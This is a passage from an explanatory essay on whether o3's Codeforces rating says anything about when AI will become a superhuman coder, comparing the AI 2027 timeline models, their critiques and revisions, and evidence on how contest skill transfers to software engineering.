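Most failed programs followed the rules for interacting with the judge but gave a wrong answer. In about a quarter of the failures, the program broke the required format, made too many queries or stopped responding. A model that could test its programs against a practice judge would probably avoid many of these errors, and the contest systems of 2026 could run code before submitting it. Li and colleagues did not test o3. A weakness on interactive problems would barely affect an overall rating anyway, because only 21 of the 584 problems in LiveCodeBench Pro are interactive.

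## What did the rating say about when AI would become a superhuman coder?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of a superhuman coder, came out less than four months after OpenAI announced the 2727 rating but does not use it. In its month-by-month story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder in March 2027. The word "Codeforces" does not appear in the scenario, its footnotes or its appendices, or in the explanation of the date in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). *Timelines Forecast* mentions one model of the o3 family, o3-mini, but not its contest results. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, used the model to combine some estimates, and Nikola Jurkovic cited its low cost on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

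The rating can still matter indirectly if success in contests leads to success in engineering, which depends on how much the two kinds of work have in common.

### What a superhuman coder has to do

Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder as an AI agent that completes the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 of these agents for each of its research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. A company with 100 research engineers would have 3,000 agents, and each would finish in a day what takes the best engineer a month. The agents must be able to work in every researcher's area of expertise, but they don't have to decide which experiments are worth running.

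Solving a Codeforces problem only requires writing a short, automatically graded program that meets an exact specification. Nobody has to maintain the program afterwards or fit it into a larger system.

In the scenario, OpenBrain's Agent-1 has roughly the skills that a high contest rating suggests. In early 2026, it solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly but is bad at even simple tasks that take many steps. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". The superhuman coder, Agent-3, arrives about a year later. Even then, OpenBrain's research on algorithms goes only about four times as fast, because of other bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour.

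### How the forecasters reached their dates

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. The first extends a trend in time horizons found by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, and an AI's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to a given level. The forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, which had a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate was that the horizon would double every 4.5 months.

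Estimates of the time horizon a superhuman coder would need varied widely. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of human work and Lifland chose 10 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but raised the figure because METR's tasks leave out many real difficulties and the people METR timed were not the best in the field.

Jurkovic's threshold comes to 240 working hours, which is 9.9 doublings from 15 minutes. Lifland's comes to 20,000 hours, or 16.3 doublings. The date then depends on whether the doublings keep a steady pace. Both forecasters thought it about equally likely that progress would accelerate, and in that case they made each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. Starting in March 2025, and leaving out their other adjustments, such as the help that AI gives to AI research, their central values lead to these dates:

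| Horizon needed | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Late 2028 | Summer 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |

A contest rating could not have replaced METR's measurements, because even solving every contest problem would not have shown whether a model could complete tasks longer than a few hours. Jurkovic's threshold is 80 times as long as a three-hour contest, and Lifland's is more than 6,000 times as long.

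The second method, which Lifland trusted more, begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks such as speeding up code or fine-tuning a small language model. Human experts had a median score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Lifland and Jurkovic projected from past scores that AI would reach 1.5, about the level of the best human, in 2026. They then listed what such a model would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, each gap would take to close. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

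| Gap to close | What a contest has instead | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a month | Several problems in a few hours | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of 500,000 lines | One short program | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no tests | Exact statements and automatic grading | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | Separate problems | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | General algorithms | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
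| Low cost and high speed | No cost limit in OpenAI's simulation | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | – | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

A Codeforces rating doesn't measure any of these gaps, including cost. OpenAI never published what o3's many attempts at each problem cost. Jurkovic expected the first systems with a superhuman coder's abilities to be too expensive, and guessed that their cost would have to fall by a factor of 10 to 100 before they were cheaper than an engineer.

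FutureSearch expected the superhuman coder much later than the other two, mostly because its forecasters allowed more time for large codebases, missing feedback, cost and unforeseen difficulties. They gave the shortest estimate of the three for how long AI would take to manage long tasks.

### The medians and their revisions

The forecasters also allowed for influences outside the two models, such as wars and regulation. With these included, their median forecasts in April 2025 were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

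None of these medians is 2027. A reader quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* found the title very odd for that reason. The reply was that 2027 was roughly each forecaster's single most likely year. The median can fall later than that year because the forecasts have a long tail of late dates. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note with the same explanation to its *AI 2027* website. The story followed a faster schedule than Lifland's. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the story's schedule was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

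Lifland revised both models in May 2025:

| Lifland's median for a superhuman coder | April 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | August 2027 | February 2029 |
| RE-Bench and gaps | December 2028 | March 2030 |

The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the first model's forecast and eight to the second's. None of the changes involved contest results.

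In June 2025 a critic who posts as titotal published a long attack on the models. One problem with the accelerating version of the time-horizon model is easy to check. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

$$4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{1-0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 seconds. Such a model will produce an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is today. Lifland had given accelerating growth a probability of 45% and Jurkovic 40%, so the choice of curve strongly influenced their results.

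In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters rejected most of the criticisms but admitted important limitations and a few errors. Fixing the problems pointed out by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters still thought that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

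One of the errors was a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development. In Lifland and Jurkovic's example, research halfway to the superhuman coder should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The bug shifted the median of the RE-Bench model by about nine months.

Kokotajlo also moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. On 31 December 2025 the forecasters announced a new model of when superhuman coders would arrive and what would follow.

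### From contests to an early date

The argument that o3's rating points to a superhuman coder soon has four steps. The Codeforces ratings of OpenAI's models rose steeply within a year. Reinforcement learning drove most of that rise. Reinforcement learning works especially well for code because a computer can run a program and check the result without human help. Engineers also write code that a computer can run and check, so the same training should soon make AI as good at engineering as it is at contests.

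In early 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that an internal model ranked around 50th in the world in competitive programming and that OpenAI might reach first place by the end of the year. That September, an OpenAI system outscored every human team at the ICPC World Finals.

Such a win suggests that AI is improving faster than many people expected, which favours an early date. But it also suggests that contest programming takes less general intelligence than they had assumed, so the win is weaker evidence about AI's other abilities. How far someone should change their forecast depends on what else they had expected a contest winner to be able to do.

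The first three steps are well supported. Kokotajlo and colleagues rely on the third, giving the ease of automatic feedback as one reason Agent-1 is so good at AI research. But they do not assume that the fourth follows automatically. In their scenario, OpenBrain lets a model think longer or make many attempts, keeps the best results, and trains the next model to reach them directly. They note that early versions of this method had worked for years on math and coding problems with clear answers. OpenBrain can use it on less clear-cut work only in 2027, once its models can judge the quality of that work well. The scenario therefore needs a further advance, and o3's rating gave no reason to expect that advance by any particular date.

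In *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*, Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch wrote that the forecasters disagreed most about missing feedback. Developers train models with feedback from people, from other models that imitate people, or from automatic tests. Schwarz found it hard to see how a company could train an AI for software tasks that take a person six months in much less time than that, if people also need six months to produce an example or check the result.

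Lifland answered that a long project contains many smaller tasks that need similar skills, and that a model able to complete huge projects must already have learned to cope with poor feedback. Jurkovic also thought it plausible that training on tasks with clear answers would carry over to other tasks. If they are right, nobody has to train a model on complete six-month projects, and Schwarz's argument is much weaker. But Lifland admitted to being surprised repeatedly that progress on easily graded benchmarks was faster than expected and its effect on real work smaller.

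Schwarz suggested communication as the most likely unforeseen difficulty. Even when people have chosen the project, a team of agents must still decide which approach to try first, divide the work and put the pieces together. Codeforces contestants work alone, so their ratings do not measure this skill.

Prediction markets offer little help with the question. One market was on whether AI would surpass all living humans in coding ability by January 2027, as predicted by AI 2027. In April 2025 its creator ruled that success in competitive programming would not be enough, because an AI would have to replace any human developer in all their technical work. But the creator also exempted technical work specific to AI research, which is what a superhuman coder does, so the market was not a direct test. It was also thin, since a bet of ten units of the site's currency moved the probability from 39%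 to 45%. Schwarz described FutureSearch's published forecast as fairly close to similar crowd forecasts.

### Does contest skill carry over to engineering?

OpenAI's own results suggest that some contest skill carries over to engineering. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing open-source software, OpenAI reported 48.9% for o1 and 71.7% for o3. The new model had improved greatly at both contests and repairs, so its training had not merely taught it contest tricks. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that the agents of mid-2025 would score 85% on this benchmark. SWE-bench is closer than contests to an engineer's job because the model has to understand code that other people wrote. But each task comes with a description of the problem, and automatic tests decide whether the repair works, so a high score provides little evidence about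 projects with vague goals.

METR's data give a rough estimate of how much that matters. METR separated its tasks by how messy they were, and Jurkovic compared when AI reached the same success rate on the tidier and the messier ones. On tasks that take people less than an hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the messier group in February 2025. A version of GPT-4 had passed that level on the tidier group in November 2023, 15 months earlier. On longer tasks the lag was seven months, but the success rate in that comparison was only about 10%, so a few tasks could have changed the result.

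These lags suggest that AI reaches the same level on messier work within about a year. That supports the optimists, but the comparison probably understates the gap between contests and real projects. Contest problems are among the tidiest tasks in programming, and even METR's messier tasks leave out difficulties that engineers face at work.

AI agents depended heavily on feedback in RE-Bench, checking their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. FutureSearch's forecasters noted that much of the agents' success came from adjusting the initial settings, which works only when a score is always available. Jurkovic estimated that making many attempts and keeping the best-scoring one was equivalent to four to eight months of progress on RE-Bench, and that this probably accounted for about a third of the feedback gap.

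o3's Codeforces rating also owed a good deal to repeated attempts, whereas an engineer whose program goes straight into use has no hidden tests to reject the first nine versions.

Familiarity with a codebase matters too, even for skilled programmers. Outside programmers took 5 to 18 times as long on tasks from METR's own code repositories as the people who regularly worked on that code. Lifland expected this gap to shrink on longer projects, because a newcomer has time to learn the codebase. A contest that uses new, short problems each time cannot show whether an AI would learn a codebase as well as a human newcomer would.
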